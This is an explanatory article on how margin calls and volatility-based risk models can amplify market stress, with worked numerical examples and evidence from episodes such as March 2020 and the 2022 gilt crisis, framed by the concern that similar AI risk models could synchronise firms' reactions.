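# Procyclical feedback when many financial institutions rely on similar AI risk models

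## Margin, risk models and procyclicality: the basics

Procyclical feedback in finance is a loop in which firms' efforts to protect themselves from a turbulent market add to the turbulence. When prices start to swing, the models that banks, funds and clearing houses use to measure risk produce larger estimates of possible loss. Firms respond by demanding more collateral from their trading partners, cutting their positions and holding on to cash. One firm doing this hardly moves prices, but if hundreds do it in the same week, their selling can push prices further, which raises the next day's risk estimates again. Central banks and regulators have worried about this loop for years and examined it closely after the market turmoil of March 2020. Artificial intelligence adds a new concern because firms that build their risk models with similar AI systems, or train them on the same data, may take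 the same defensive steps at the same time.

Collateral calls are a well-documented part of the loop. Following one requires a few terms from the derivatives markets.

### Positions and margin

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a share index. A firm's holding of derivatives is called its position, and it gains or loses value as that price moves. A futures contract is one of the simplest derivatives. One side agrees to buy, and the other to sell, a fixed quantity at a fixed price on a later date.

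Suppose an airline agrees to buy 1,000 barrels of oil from a producer in six months at $80 a barrel, so that both know the price in advance. A week later the same contract trades at $78. The airline has promised to pay $2,000 more than the oil is now worth, so it has lost that amount and the producer has gained it. The loss could grow to many times $2,000 over the remaining months, and the airline might go bankrupt before it pays.

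Margin is the collateral that the parties hand over so that such a default does not leave the other side with a loss. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by the international standard-setters for banks, payment systems and securities markets, defines the two kinds of margin.

Variation margin settles losses that have already happened. In derivatives markets the losing side pays it at least once a day, typically in cash. When the oil price drops to $78, the airline pays $2,000 and the producer receives $2,000, so neither owes the other anything for past price changes.

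Initial margin covers losses that may occur after one side defaults. If the airline stops paying, someone has to sell its contract, and the price may fall further before they find a buyer. Either side could default, so both the airline and the producer deposit initial margin, say $3,000 each, and get it back when they close their positions. They can often post safe securities such as government bonds instead of cash.

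### The path of a margin call

On a futures exchange, a central counterparty (CCP), or clearing house, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so the airline and the producer do not rely on each other's promises. If the airline fails, the CCP still owes the producer its gains, and it uses the airline's margin to cover what the airline owed. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments moved more derivatives trading into CCPs, which made CCPs' margin decisions matter far more to everyone else.

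A CCP deals directly only with its clearing members, usually banks and brokers. The airline is a client of one of them. When the airline's positions lose value over a day, the CCP revalues them and demands the shortfall from the clearing member, which demands it from the airline. The clearing member has to pay on the CCP's timetable, even if the airline's money has not arrived.

That timetable is short. CPMI-IOSCO's *Streamlining variation margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), which drew on a survey of 28 CCPs, found that end-of-day calls usually fall due in the next clearing session. Most of the CCPs also make calls during the day, with notice ranging from ten minutes to two and a half hours. The majority gave at least an hour. The German CCP Eurex allows 30 minutes. In that time, according to Eurex Clearing's *Collateral management*, the clearing member can make trades that reduce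 its risk, authorise a debit or deliver securities. If it does nothing, Eurex debits its cash account automatically. Overnight shortfalls in euros and dollars fall due by 08:00 the next morning. The *Finance Procedures* (2020) of ICE Clear Europe, a London CCP, required overnight payments by 09:00 and unscheduled ones within an hour.

Clients tend to get more time. The Singapore exchange operator SGX gives clearing members one trading day to issue a call to a client, though it lets them call more often. JD Supra's *The One Business Day Margin Call Requirement under CFTC Regulation §1.44* explains that in the United States, a client gets a call when its account falls below the maintenance margin, but generally has to bring the account back up to the higher initial margin. A small further loss can therefore produce a much larger call. Industry respondents told CPMI-IOSCO that most clearing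 members do not pass intraday calls on to their clients, so a clearing member may be funding its clients' losses from its own cash for some hours.

If the margin is not paid, the CCP closes out some or all of the contracts, according to the UK government's guidance *Margin payments on exchange-traded contracts*. Closing out means trading the position away at whatever price is then available.

### Inside a margin model

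Calculating variation margin takes little more than an up-to-date price, but initial margin requires a model because it depends on how much a position could lose between a default and the end of the close-out.

Many CCPs start from value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. If *L* is the loss and *α* the probability, known as the confidence level, then

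VaR(*α*) = the smallest amount *x* for which P(*L* > *x*) ≤ 1 − *α*.

In the oil example, the CCP might collect the contract's daily price moves over the last 500 trading days and rank them by size, ignoring direction because it has to cover a default by either side. If the six largest moves were $4.50, $4.00, $3.60, $3.40, $3.20 and $3.00 a barrel, only five of the 500 moves, or 1%, were larger than $3.00. The 99% VaR on a 1,000-barrel contract is therefore $3,000, which is the initial margin assumed above.

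Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond the VaR, so it measures how bad the worst 1% of days are, which VaR does not. Here, expected shortfall is the average of the five largest moves, or $3,740.

Several other choices shape the result:

- **Confidence level.** At 99.8%, only one move in 500 may exceed the margin, so the oil margin would be $4,000. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found levels between 99% and 99.87% for exchange-traded derivatives, with the vast majority of CCPs at 99%.
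- **Lookback period.** This is the stretch of past data from which the model estimates risk. Suppose a few wild weeks add five moves larger than $4.50, while five quiet days drop out of the 500-day window. The sixth-largest move is now $4.50, and the margin jumps from $3,000 to $4,500. With a lookback of 2,500 days, about ten years, the margin would rest on the 26th-largest move, and five new extremes would only shift it to what used to be the 21st-largest. That is usually a much smaller step.
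- **Close-out period.** CCPs assume between one and five days to dispose of a defaulter's exchange-traded derivatives, and between two and ten for shares. If daily price moves are independent of one another, typical losses grow with the square root of time, so four days call for about twice the margin of one.
- **Add-ons.** The core model covers ordinary price moves. CCPs charge extra for other risks, for instance where a position is so large that selling it would itself drive the price down.

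BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO advised against judging any of these settings alone, since a lenient choice in one can go with a strict choice in another. A CCP can test the whole model by backtesting, which compares past margins with the losses that followed. A loss larger than the margin is called an exceedance. If the oil price moves by $4.60 on a day when the margin is $3,000, the CCP would have been $1,600 short had the losing side defaulted. A model set at 99% should produce two or three exceedances in a year of 250 trading days, and only clearly more than that suggests that the model underestimates risk.

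### Why prudent margin can strain the system

A CCP has good reason to ask for more initial margin when price swings grow. If it does not, and a clearing member fails, the uncovered loss can fall on the other members through the default fund they all pay into. Gurrola-Perez observed in *Procyclicality of central counterparty margin models* that a model of market risk must by definition be sensitive to changes in that risk, so margin tends to rise when risk does.

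The difficulty is where the cash goes. Suppose the price falls by another dollar on the day the CCP raises the oil margin from $3,000 to $4,500.

| | Airline (buyer) | Producer (seller) | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation margin | pays $1,000 | receives $1,000 | passes it on |
| Extra initial margin | pays $1,500 | pays $1,500 | holds $3,000 more |
| Net effect | −$2,500 | −$500 | +$3,000 |

Variation margin moves cash from the loser to the winner, so the market as a whole has as much cash as before. Initial margin is collateral that both sides post and the CCP holds. On this day even the producer, who made money, has to come up with $500. Across the market, the initial margin that CCPs required rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020.

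CCPs do not always pass on variation margin promptly either. CPMI-IOSCO reported that many collect it during the day but pay the winners only hours later, or in the next overnight cycle. About two thirds of the CCPs offset initial and variation margin to some degree, so winners can use their gains to meet at least part of a new demand. At the others, the producer would have to find the full $1,500 and receive its $1,000 separately.

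A solvent firm can still fail to raise cash in time to meet a margin call. The ESRB (2020), the European Union's board for monitoring risks to the financial system as a whole, described the wider use of collateral as transforming credit risk into liquidity risk. Credit risk is the danger that the other side never pays, and liquidity risk is the danger of not having the right collateral at short notice. Liquidity risk is greatest when many firms are looking for the same collateral. Some will sell assets to raise cash, and if enough of them sell the same assets, prices fall. Those falls feed into that evening's variation margin calls and into initial margin models over the following weeks.

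Regulators call this problem procyclicality. The 2012 Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, the international standards for CCPs, give the usual definition, which BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) repeats. The definition covers changes in risk management that move in step with the ups and downs of markets, business activity or lending, and that "may cause or exacerbate financial instability".

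Almost any effective margin model meets the first condition. The disagreement is about whether it meets the second, which depends on how far and how fast margin rises (its responsiveness) and on how much spare cash firms hold when the call comes. Under the Principles, margin may therefore rise, but CCPs should keep their requirements relatively stable and conservative as far as is practicable and prudent. In practice this often means a floor or buffer that holds margin up in quiet times.

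When volatility is low, a responsive model lets firms carry large positions on little collateral. They then have to fund or sell those positions when volatility returns. *The role of margin requirements and haircuts in procyclicality* (2010), from the Bank for International Settlements, treated both the build-up of borrowing in good times and the selling afterwards as targets for policy.

The severity of a shock also depends on how many models respond to it in the same way. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found that even CCPs clearing the same kind of product use different confidence levels, lookback periods and close-out assumptions, which affect the size and speed of their margin increases. For trades outside CCPs, by contrast, most banks subject to the international margin rules calculate initial margin with the same model, the Standard Initial Margin Model, which is designed to respond more slowly to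 volatility than CCPs' models. A shared model therefore produces a rush for cash only if it responds quickly or its users act on it in the same way at the same time.

Risk models drive other decisions besides margin. Banks and funds also use them to set trading limits, credit lines and the size of their own positions, mostly out of public view. An AI risk model is a machine-learning or language-model system whose output leads a firm to change margin or any of these other settings. Such models could make estimates more accurate and reactions faster. They could also make firms' estimates and reactions more alike, if firms buy from the same suppliers or train on the same data. The question is then what happens to the feedback loop when many firms' models, increasingly built with AI, react alike.

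## How a risk model turns volatility into forced selling

The feedback loop can start with one risk model and one firm that is short of cash:

1. The price of an asset falls sharply.
2. The risk model processes the fall and produces a higher estimate of volatility, the typical size of price moves.
3. The clearing house or lender raises margin, or the firm's own risk limits tighten.
4. The firm cannot find the extra cash, so it sells part of its position.
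5. The sale pushes the price down further, and the next estimate of volatility reflects that fall too.

Internal limits can force a firm to sell even when nobody asks it for collateral. Many firms keep their value-at-risk below a set amount of capital. If price moves follow a normal distribution, the largest position the limit allows is inversely proportional to estimated volatility, so it halves when the estimate doubles.

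Steps 2 and 3 are nearly automatic. Steps 4 and 5 depend on how much cash the firm has and who is willing to buy, and these two factors determine whether the loop continues.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm has bought 100 contracts and has no spare cash beyond the margin it has already posted. Each day, its clearing house updates the contract's variance, which is the square of its volatility, using the latest daily return:

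new variance = *d* × old variance + (1 − *d*) × (return)²

The formula is an exponentially weighted moving average, which *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) describes as a popular way of forecasting volatility. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on each day's return shrinks. With *d* = 0.97, that weight halves after about 23 trading days. Margin is proportional to volatility.

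Volatility starts at 1% a day, and then the price falls 5% in a day. With *d* = 0.97, the new variance is 0.97 × 1² + 0.03 × 5² = 1.72, so volatility is √1.72, or 1.31%, and margin rises by 31%. Leaving aside for now the firm's loss on the fall itself, the posted margin that supported 100 contracts now supports 100/1.31, or 76, so the firm has to sell 24% of its position.

If selling 1% of the original position moves the price by 0.1%, the sale lowers the price by another 2.4%. The variance becomes 0.97 × 1.72 + 0.03 × 2.4² = 1.84, and margin rises by about another 3%. The firm sells two or three more contracts, which lowers the price by about 0.25%. The volatility estimate then starts to fall, and the feedback fades.

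A model that forgets faster gives a stronger loop:

| | *d* = 0.94 | *d* = 0.97 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until a return's weight halves | 11 | 23 | 69 |
| First rise in margin | 56% | 31% | 11% |
| Share of position sold | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Further fall in price | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Second rise in margin | 12% | 3% | none |

Under the formula, the new variance exceeds the old one only if the day's return is larger than the current volatility estimate. Forced selling therefore raises margin again, and keeps the loop going, only while it moves the price by more than that estimate. With *d* = 0.99, the sale moves the price by 1.0%, which is below the estimate of 1.1%, so margin stops rising immediately.

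### What stops the loop and what makes it grow

Spare cash breaks the loop at step 4. If the firm had kept a reserve worth 31% of its margin, it could have met the call at *d* = 0.97 without selling anything. A reserve worth 10% would have reduced the sale from 24% of the position to 16%. But a reserve helps in a crisis only if the firm is allowed to spend it. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand illustrate this with a story from the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a traveller reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

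A ready buyer breaks the loop at step 5. If someone with cash takes the 24 contracts at the going price, the firm still has a smaller position, but the price does not move. The next day's variance is 0.97 × 1.72 = 1.67, and margin begins to fall. (Floors and buffers inside the margin model itself act earlier, at step 3, and a later section applies them to this example.)

The loop grows when buyers are scarce. Suppose that selling 1% of the position moves the price by 0.5% instead of 0.1%. With *d* = 0.97, the first forced sale lowers the price by 11.9%, more than twice the original 5% shock. Margin rises by another 85%, and the next sale lowers the price by 17.5%. The loop ends after two smaller rounds, mainly because the firm has little left to sell. By then it has sold three quarters of its position, and the price is 37% below where it started. The first forced sale lowers the price by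 more than the original shock if selling 1% of the position moves the price by more than about 0.21%.

A price fall forces more selling when markets have been quiet. If volatility had started at 0.5% instead of 1%, the same 5% fall would have nearly doubled the margin and forced the firm to sell half its position. Starting from 2%, the fall would have raised margin by only about 8%. Low margin also lets firms hold their largest positions in calm periods, when the model reacts most strongly to a fall.

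The example has only one firm. The case of several firms selling at once comes up later, with the history of shared models.

### Margin spirals and loss spirals

It is not obvious that a margin model should raise requirements after a price falls. If the price fell only because buyers were slow to arrive, it will probably recover, and a loan against the asset has become safer. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007; final version 2009) shows when lenders would raise margin anyway and what would follow.

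Their model has three groups. Customers want to buy or sell, but they may arrive at different times. Speculators, such as dealers and hedge funds, buy from early sellers and hold the asset until buyers arrive. Financiers lend to the speculators and set margin at the value-at-risk. The total margin on a speculator's positions cannot exceed its capital, and the speculator cannot raise more capital quickly. Volatility also clusters, so a big change in an asset's underlying value makes further big changes more likely.

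The result depends on what financiers know. Those who know the underlying value lower the margin on a purchase when the price falls below that value, because the expected recovery cushions them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call such margins stabilising. Financiers who see only prices cannot tell a shortage of buyers from bad news. They treat the fall as a sign of higher volatility and raise margin. In one numerical example, the margin per share is

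2.326 × (5 + 0.3 × size of the latest price change),

where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 1% chance of a larger loss. With no price change the margin is 11.6. After a fall of 10 it is 18.6. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that this case is closer to real margin-setting, which relies mainly on past price moves.

In the same example, the price was 130 in the previous period, the underlying value is now 120, and customers want to sell 40 shares. At a margin of 18.6 per share, speculators with capital of 750 can hold just over 40 shares, so the price can settle at 120. It can also settle far lower, where the margin is higher and speculators can afford fewer shares. If speculators lose 150 of their capital, the price can no longer settle at 120, and only the low price remains possible. A modest loss can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the market's ability to absorb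 sales.

Once prices are in the bad region, two spirals amplify further shocks.

The worked example above is a **margin spiral**, in which speculators lose capital and buy less, so prices swing more. Financiers then raise margin, so speculators can buy even less.

A **loss spiral** can occur even if margin stays the same. When the price of an asset falls, speculators who already own it lose capital and have to sell. Suppose a firm holds a $100 million position backed by $10 million of capital, with margin at 10%. A 5% fall in price costs it $5 million. The remaining $5 million supports a position of only $50 million, so the firm has to sell $45 million of the $95 million it now holds.

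The two spirals strengthen each other, and a formula in the paper makes clear how. Suppose customers are selling and speculators lose $1 of capital. The price then falls by

1 / (*k* − *l*).

Here *k* is the capital that speculators save when the price drops by $1, because customers then offer fewer shares for sale, and *l* is the extra capital they need after the same drop to meet higher margins and cover losses on existing positions. The expression also equals 1/*k* + *l*/*k*² + *l*²/*k*³ + …, in which each successive term adds another round of the feedback loop.

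If either higher margin or losses alone make *l* equal to 30% of *k*, the price falls 1.4 times as far as it would without feedback. If both operate, *l* is 60% of *k* and the price falls 2.5 times as far, so the extra fall is larger than the two separate extra falls combined. As *l* approaches *k*, the fall grows without limit. The loop fades if a lower price frees more capital than it uses up, and grows if it uses up more than it frees.

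Higher margin requirements also affect short sellers. Those who run short of cash have to buy the asset back, which pushes its price up. But short sellers have just made money from the fall in price, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that market-making firms tend to own more than they have sold short. This helps explain why markets become illiquid more often when prices are falling.

The stock market crash of October 1987 fits the description well. The margin on one S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that month. By the end of trading on 19 October, thirteen of the specialist firms responsible for orderly trading on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left. One New York bank raised margins for certain borrowers from 20% to 25%, and another raised them from 25% to 30% for all specialists. These facts do not show how much of the crash the spirals caused.

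### Endogenous risk

Standard risk models ignore how the firm's own trading affects the market. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compared this to treating a market like roulette, where bets don't affect the spin. They thought poker was a better comparison, since the outcome depends on what the other players do. They called shocks that arise and grow inside the system endogenous risk, and those that come from outside exogenous risk. Endogenous risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

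Danielsson and Shin illustrated this with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that opened in June 2000 and closed soon afterwards because it swayed so badly. A small sway made the walkers all adjust their stance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. In the engineers' later tests, the movement grew only slightly with each extra walker up to 156, then sharply when ten more joined. Danielsson and Shin put the chance of a thousand people falling into step close to one, because sooner or later a gust of wind would start the process, whereas an engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have put it at almost zero.

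Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand modelled the idea with two kinds of investor. Financial institutions maximise profit but must keep their value-at-risk no higher than their capital. Value investors buy more as the price falls. The institutions are risk-neutral, caring only about average returns, so only the value-at-risk limit can make them cut risk. All investors forecast volatility correctly, including the effect of the institutions' own trading.

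In the model, volatility depends heavily on how much capital the institutions have. News alone would produce volatility of 40% a year. When capital is ample, the institutions absorb shocks and volatility stays below 40%. As capital shrinks, their value-at-risk limits force them to sell into falling markets and volatility climbs well above 40%. If they lose all their capital, they drop out and volatility returns to 40%. Markets can therefore be calmer for long periods under these limits, but Danielsson and colleagues warn that this calm encourages firms to build up the positions they later have to sell. They conclude that risk models are likely to underestimate risk in quiet times and overestimate it in a crisis.

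Real firms estimate volatility from past data, which adds a delay. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) models a bank that estimates volatility with the same kind of moving average as the worked example. The bank sets its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, in inverse proportion to estimated volatility. It trades with a fund that buys when the price is below the asset's underlying value. At low leverage, the price settles down. At higher leverage, it goes through irregular cycles in which a slow rise ends in a crash, even without an outside shock. At still higher leverage, the price can go to zero or infinity.

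The leverage the system can bear depends on the bank's size relative to the fund and on how fast the bank adjusts. A bank that moves slowly towards its target can safely carry much more leverage, because its sales are spread out and the price has time to recover. The model is rough. When Aymanns and colleagues set it up so that prices halved about every ten years, the bank's leverage came out at around 6, against about 20 in reality. The model is therefore better evidence about which conditions matter than about how much leverage makes real markets unstable.

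*The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) used an earlier version of the model to test the remedy of letting banks borrow more when volatility is high. This could raise the level of leverage at which the system became unstable, but it never made the system stable at all levels of leverage.

### Is it feedback or just bad news?

Selling and falling prices occur together whichever one causes the other. Bad news lowers the value of an asset and makes people want to sell it. Volatility may rise because the world has become more uncertain. Higher margin is then a correct response, and firms sell together because they have all learned the same thing. On this view, feedback explains little. Danielsson and colleagues partly agree, noting that markets often make large moves on economic news without any crisis.

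Researchers have two main ways to tell whether news or forced selling caused prices to fall. They can compare assets that the same news should affect equally but that differ in how many of their owners are under pressure to sell. They can also check whether prices recover, since a fall caused by news has no particular reason to reverse.

Studies disagree about whether forced selling depresses prices. *Smoke without fire* (Bidder, Coen and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides, summarises the dispute. A well-known 2007 study by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford found that selling by mutual funds facing withdrawals depressed prices. Later work showed that a popular refinement of their measure was built in a way that linked it to returns, and correcting this left little evidence of an effect. A comparison of bonds from the same issuer also found little effect.

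Bidder and colleagues tried again with data on bond trades by UK-regulated firms from January 2019 to July 2020. For each bond, they measured how heavily its traders were selling other bonds, since heavy selling of other bonds suggests that the traders needed cash and were not just reacting to news about this one. They then compared bonds from the same issuer in the same week to remove the effect of news about the issuer. Moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile of selling lowered returns by 0.64 percentage points, and the effect more than doubled in the turmoil of March 2020. The findings are preliminary, and some of the selling they measured may not have been forced. The larger effect under stress still matters for the loop because, in the worked example, a larger price response turns a fading loop into a growing one.

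*Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* (Bian, He and colleagues, 2018) examines the Chinese stock market crash of 2015 using records from hundreds of thousands of accounts that had bought shares with borrowed money. Each account had a maximum leverage, beyond which the lender could take it over and sell the shares. Investors sold more as they neared this limit, and the link was two to three times as strong on days when the market fell. The tenth of stocks most exposed to such accounts returned about 5 percentage points less than the least exposed tenth over 10 to 15 trading days. The gap closed within 30 to 40 days.

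That reversal is hard to explain by news about the companies. But the market as a whole did not recover, and Bian and colleagues caution that they have not shown forced selling to be the ultimate cause of the slump. Shares may have been overpriced. In their view, borrowing helped turn a correction into a crash.

Forced selling by liability-driven investment funds contributed to a fall in UK government bond (gilt) prices in September 2022. These funds hold gilts with borrowed money on behalf of pension schemes. On 23 September the government announced a budget that alarmed investors, and gilt prices fell. The funds' ratio of assets to capital, which was below 2 at the start of the month, jumped to 2.8, and they sold £25.3 billion of gilts.

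*Fire Sales of Safe Assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) compares gilts of almost the same maturity, traded within the same hour, that differed in how much of them the funds had owned beforehand. The budget should have affected these gilts equally. By the paper's most cautious estimate, forced selling had lowered prices by 6.87% at the worst point, and the discount was gone by the end of October. The paper attributes at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts in the days after the budget to the funds. News can account for the rest, so both are needed to explain the fall.

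The episode also shows that available cash and potential buyers may not reach the market in time. The pension schemes behind the funds had ample assets, but transfers often needed trustees' approval, and the funds could not wait. Where many schemes shared one fund, each had a reason to hold back and let the others pay. Hedge funds had profited from the fall and could have bought, but they seem to have waited for prices to drop further. The Bank of England stepped in as a buyer from 28 September to 14 October. Dutch pension funds also faced calls in 2022 as interest rates rose, but according to BIS's *Leverage and liquidity backstops*, they could draw directly on their own cash and liquid assets and quickly raised what they needed.

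The Chinese and British studies are good evidence for the loss spiral. In both cases falling prices pushed borrowers towards their limits, and their selling lowered prices further. The studies are weaker evidence for the margin spiral, in which a volatility model raises the margin requirement. The Chinese limits were fixed in advance, and the British study measured the effect of the funds' sales without separating out any sales caused by higher margins. The case for the margin spiral depends more on theory and on episodes such as 1987, when margins and forced sales rose together.

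## Margin calls in the March 2020 dash for cash

In March 2020, clearing houses around the world sharply raised their margin requirements, and investors sold even the safest government bonds to get cash. Because the two happened together, the episode is the best-documented test of whether margin calls force firms to sell.

### From record highs to the dash for cash

Share prices in the United States and continental Europe reached record highs on 19 February 2020. Two days later, Italy announced its first local lockdowns against Covid-19. Investors began to sell shares and buy government bonds, as they usually do when they are worried. In early March, the big oil-producing countries failed to agree on output cuts, and the oil price fell steeply.

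In mid-March, the flight to safety turned into a "dash for cash", according to the *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The World Health Organisation declared a pandemic on 11 March, and investors started selling safe assets along with risky ones. Between 10 and 18 March, the yields on ten-year British and American government bonds rose by more than half a percentage point, which means their prices fell. On 16 March the S&P 500, the main US share index, fell 12% in its worst day since 1987.

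Central banks ended the episode by lending heavily and buying assets. On 19 March the Bank of England announced £200 billion of asset purchases, and on 23 March the US Federal Reserve promised to buy government bonds in whatever amounts were needed. Share prices stopped falling in Europe on 18 March and in the United States on 23 March.

### How much margin rose

The most complete figures come from four surveys that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO ran in 2021. The CCP survey covered 69 clearing services at about 50 CCPs, the vast majority of the industry. The other three surveys drew replies from 63 banks and brokers, 48 clients and 26 regulators. The CCP totals are therefore reliable, but a survey of 48 clients could easily have missed the few in serious trouble.

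Daily variation margin calls by CCPs rose from about $25 billion in February to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March, and exceeded $100 billion on five more days that month. More than two thirds of the peak came from CCPs that clear shares and exchange-traded derivatives, such as futures. On 9 March, CCPs called $70 billion during the day and $84 billion at the end of it, which add up to more than $140 billion because some payments cancelled out. The intraday calls affected even firms that were owed money, because many CCPs pass on intraday payments only later.

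Initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and the middle of March. The increase varied widely by market:

- **Exchange-traded derivatives:** 62%. These made up almost half of all required initial margin, and accounted for about two thirds of the total increase.
- **Shares:** more than 300%, from a much smaller base.
- **Interest-rate swaps and currency derivatives:** about 20%. Interest-rate swaps are contracts that exchange fixed for variable interest payments.

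Daily initial margin calls peaked at about half the size of the largest variation margin calls. But initial margin hardly changes in normal times, so the peak calls were more than 20 times their usual size and harder to plan for. Firms also deposited about $115 billion more than CCPs required, which brought the total increase in collateral at CCPs to $415 billion.

### Separating the models from the trading

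Initial margin can rise because the model requires more for each position or because firms hold larger positions. To separate the two, BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO asked CCPs for a static-portfolio calculation. Each CCP calculated the margin that positions open at the beginning of March would have required on every later day if nobody had traded.

Suppose a firm held 100 oil contracts on 2 March, at a margin of $3,000 each, and 120 two weeks later, at $4,500 each. Its margin rose 80%, from $300,000 to $540,000. If it had kept only the original 100 contracts, its margin would have risen 50%, to $450,000. That 50% reflects the market and the model, and the other 30 percentage points reflect the firm's own trading.

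Across all CCPs, margin on the static portfolios rose about as much as actual margin. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO concluded that most of the increase came from volatility and the models' reaction to it, although heavier trading also contributed in early March. After the middle of the month, actual margin in some markets fell below the static figure because firms had cut their positions. The cuts could reflect forced selling or a choice to take less risk.

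Because the method works on totals, risk cuts at some firms can hide increases at others. It also cannot separate volatility from the model's reaction to volatility, because a CCP's margin reflects both. A model that reacted more slowly would have raised margin less in the same market. Initial margin on trades outside CCPs, which most banks calculate with the slower Standard Initial Margin Model, stayed roughly flat in March 2020.

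BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO also compared margin with the volatility of the most important price at each CCP. In a few cases that volatility more than quadrupled. Margin rose less than volatility in every case, so the models damped the shock to some extent, though the amount differed across CCPs.

### How CCPs differed

Some CCPs for exchange-traded derivatives did not raise the initial margin they held, while others more than doubled it. The largest increases tended to be at small CCPs. The variation comes partly from the products, because share-index futures were far more volatile in March 2020 than metals or farm products, and partly from the models, which used different lookback periods, confidence levels and floors.

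The speed of a margin increase matters as much as its size, since a firm can usually find cash if it has enough time. On static portfolios, the largest five-day rise averaged about a third, and the largest one-day rise about 10%. Some of the largest CCPs raised requirements by more than 50% in five days, and a few small ones by more than 150%.

Most of the rise in margin came early, between 6 and 13 March, according to the Financial Stability Board. Rules designed to hold margin steady seem to have delayed the increase by only a few days.

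Despite these increases, many CCPs had exceedances (losses larger than the margin) in February and March. These were generally worth less than 15% of the CCPs' default funds, but reached 30% for CCPs that clear bonds. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found no clear relationship between raising margin quickly and avoiding exceedances. Several CCPs for exchange-traded derivatives had large exceedances and also more than doubled their margin, most likely because their margin was too low when the shock came.

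### Who paid, and where they found the cash

Regulators' data, mostly from the United States and the euro area, show that investment funds, and banks that clear through other banks, paid out more variation margin than they received. Insurers and pension funds received money until about the middle of March, while long-term interest rates were falling, and then had to pay most of it back when rates rose. Hedge funds' payments generally moved the other way. The variation margin they paid and received grew more than tenfold, the largest change of any client group. Client initial margin rose by about 45% overall, but by only about 20% for hedge funds.

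Clients met at least 93% of calls on the day they were due, and 55% said that margin on cleared derivatives had not increased their need for cash. They paid mainly from bank deposits, but they sold assets more often than in February and borrowed more through repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds.

The share of all clients who found their largest margin calls completely unpredictable rose from 14% in February to 26% in March. The share was 31% among small and medium-sized clients and 16% among large ones.

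Banks and brokers could meet margin calls far more easily. Even among those hit hardest relative to their resources, margin payments typically stayed below 2.5% of available cash and liquid assets.

### Did margin calls cause the selling?

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO concluded that margins "were not the sole or predominant cause" of the dash for cash. They also reported that clients had generally avoided fire sales (hurried sales at low prices), partly because central banks stepped in.

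Margin calls were not the only reason to want cash. Companies that expected to lose revenue drew on their bank credit lines. Investors pulled $125 billion, or 11% of assets, out of US prime money market funds, which hold short-term company debt and which many investors treat like bank accounts. Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion of US government bonds (Treasuries). By comparison, the Financial Stability Board estimated that the rise in initial margin at CCPs equalled only 2–3% of the cash held by banks in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan.

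That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the firms that had to pay were often insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which cannot count on banks' cash reaching them in time. The absence of fire sales is also hard to interpret because central banks were buying bonds and lending freely. Several studies therefore focus on particular groups of investors, and the most convincing one concerns UK gilts.

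British insurers held more than £270 billion of dollar assets at the end of 2019. Their obligations are mostly in pounds, so they hedge by agreeing in advance to sell dollars at a fixed price. When the dollar rises, they lose money on these hedges and have to pay variation margin, usually in cash because dealers often refuse bonds. The dollar gained more than 10% against the pound between 10 and 18 March 2020.

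*Unintended Consequences of Holding Dollar Assets* (Czech, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of almost every gilt trade and found that insurers and pension funds lost nearly £8 billion in variation margin on these hedges in that period. They sold nearly £4 billion of gilts and borrowed over £2 billion more through repos. These investors normally buy and hold gilts.

Czech and colleagues offer three reasons to doubt that the insurers and pension funds sold gilts simply because they had decided gilts were risky. First, the firms that lost more on their hedges sold more gilts, with a 1% larger loss associated with 0.42% more sales. The size of a firm's hedges depended mainly on how many dollar assets it had bought before the crisis, which should have nothing to do with its opinion of gilts. Second, nearly all the sales linked to margin took place between 3pm and 6pm, around when dealers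 usually calculate the day's margin. Before the crisis, the same firms had spread their trades over the day. Third, the cost of insuring against a British government default rose much less than gilt yields did.

The sales also seem to have moved prices. Long-dated gilts that the group sold more heavily, by one standard deviation, returned 0.82 percentage points less per day. Czech and colleagues estimate that this was more than half of the total price movement. The effect disappeared within the following month, which suggests that forced selling caused it rather than news. The estimated share is surprisingly high because the group supplied about a third of the £12 billion of gilts that came onto the market that week, although it sold mainly long-dated gilts.

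The direction of causation is also disputed. *An unintended consequence of holding dollar assets* (Czech, Huang and colleagues, 2022) summarised an earlier version of the work, and a reader named Antonio Foglia argued that it had the causation backwards. In his account, rising yields caused losses on hedged bonds, and investors responded by cutting their hedges, which pushed up the dollar. The later paper found that British insurers and pension funds did not cut their dollar hedges that week, so they are unlikely to have moved the exchange rate. Investors elsewhere may have done so, but that would only change the explanation for the dollar's rise. It would not explain why the British firms with the largest margin losses sold the most gilts.

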